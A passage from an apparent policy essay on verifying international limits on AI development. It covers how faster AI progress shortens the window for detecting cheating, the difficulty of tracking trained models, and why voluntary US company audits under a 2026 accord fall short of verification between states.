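Suppose a race would take 24 months and the honest state needs six months to detect cheating and respond. Then λ is 0.25 and the trust threshold in the example is 50%. If AI progress were twice as fast, the race would take 12 months, λ would be 0.5, and the game would be on the edge of a prisoner's dilemma. If the race took eight months, each state would cheat even though the inspectors were as good as before.

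Progress may already have sped up this much at one company. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This estimate is a reason not to assume that inspectors will have years. But superintelligence won't necessarily arrive in half the time, because progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to everything else.

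METR needed Anthropic's internal data to reach its estimate, and no satellite could have provided that data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Proof conflicted with secrecy here too, even though Anthropic had invited METR in.

A state could also stay within a limit on computing and still move far ahead if its researchers secretly found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation. An agreement would therefore need to restrict some research, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work. He points out that few people can advance the most capable systems, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret program. But restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research, especially since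 the agreement Barnett describes would still let people run existing models.

Detection is much less useful after training has finished. Barnett notes that a system that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, and that the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a forbidden model. An inspection system that takes six months to detect a three-month training run is therefore close to useless, however accurate it is.

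### The auditors promised in Washington

The United States has begun arranging some outside checks on AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

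These audits may improve safety within the companies, but they fall far short of verification between states. The accord is voluntary, covers only American companies, and gives neither China nor the United States the right to inspect the other's companies. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company with excellent internal controls could still be racing, and neither government has agreed to a limit on development that an auditor could check.

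A Chinese official who wanted to know whether OpenAI had slowed down would therefore learn little from an auditor OpenAI had hired. The official might learn more if the auditor used methods that Chinese experts had examined, and if Chinese companies accepted the same checks. Baker and colleagues suggest developing such methods through voluntary pilot programs with companies. The six companies could, for instance, let auditors install power sensors in one data center and invite outside experts to try to fool them. Before two governments have to depend on such sensors, the test would help show how quickly they can expose a cheater, though it wouldn't verify anything about China.
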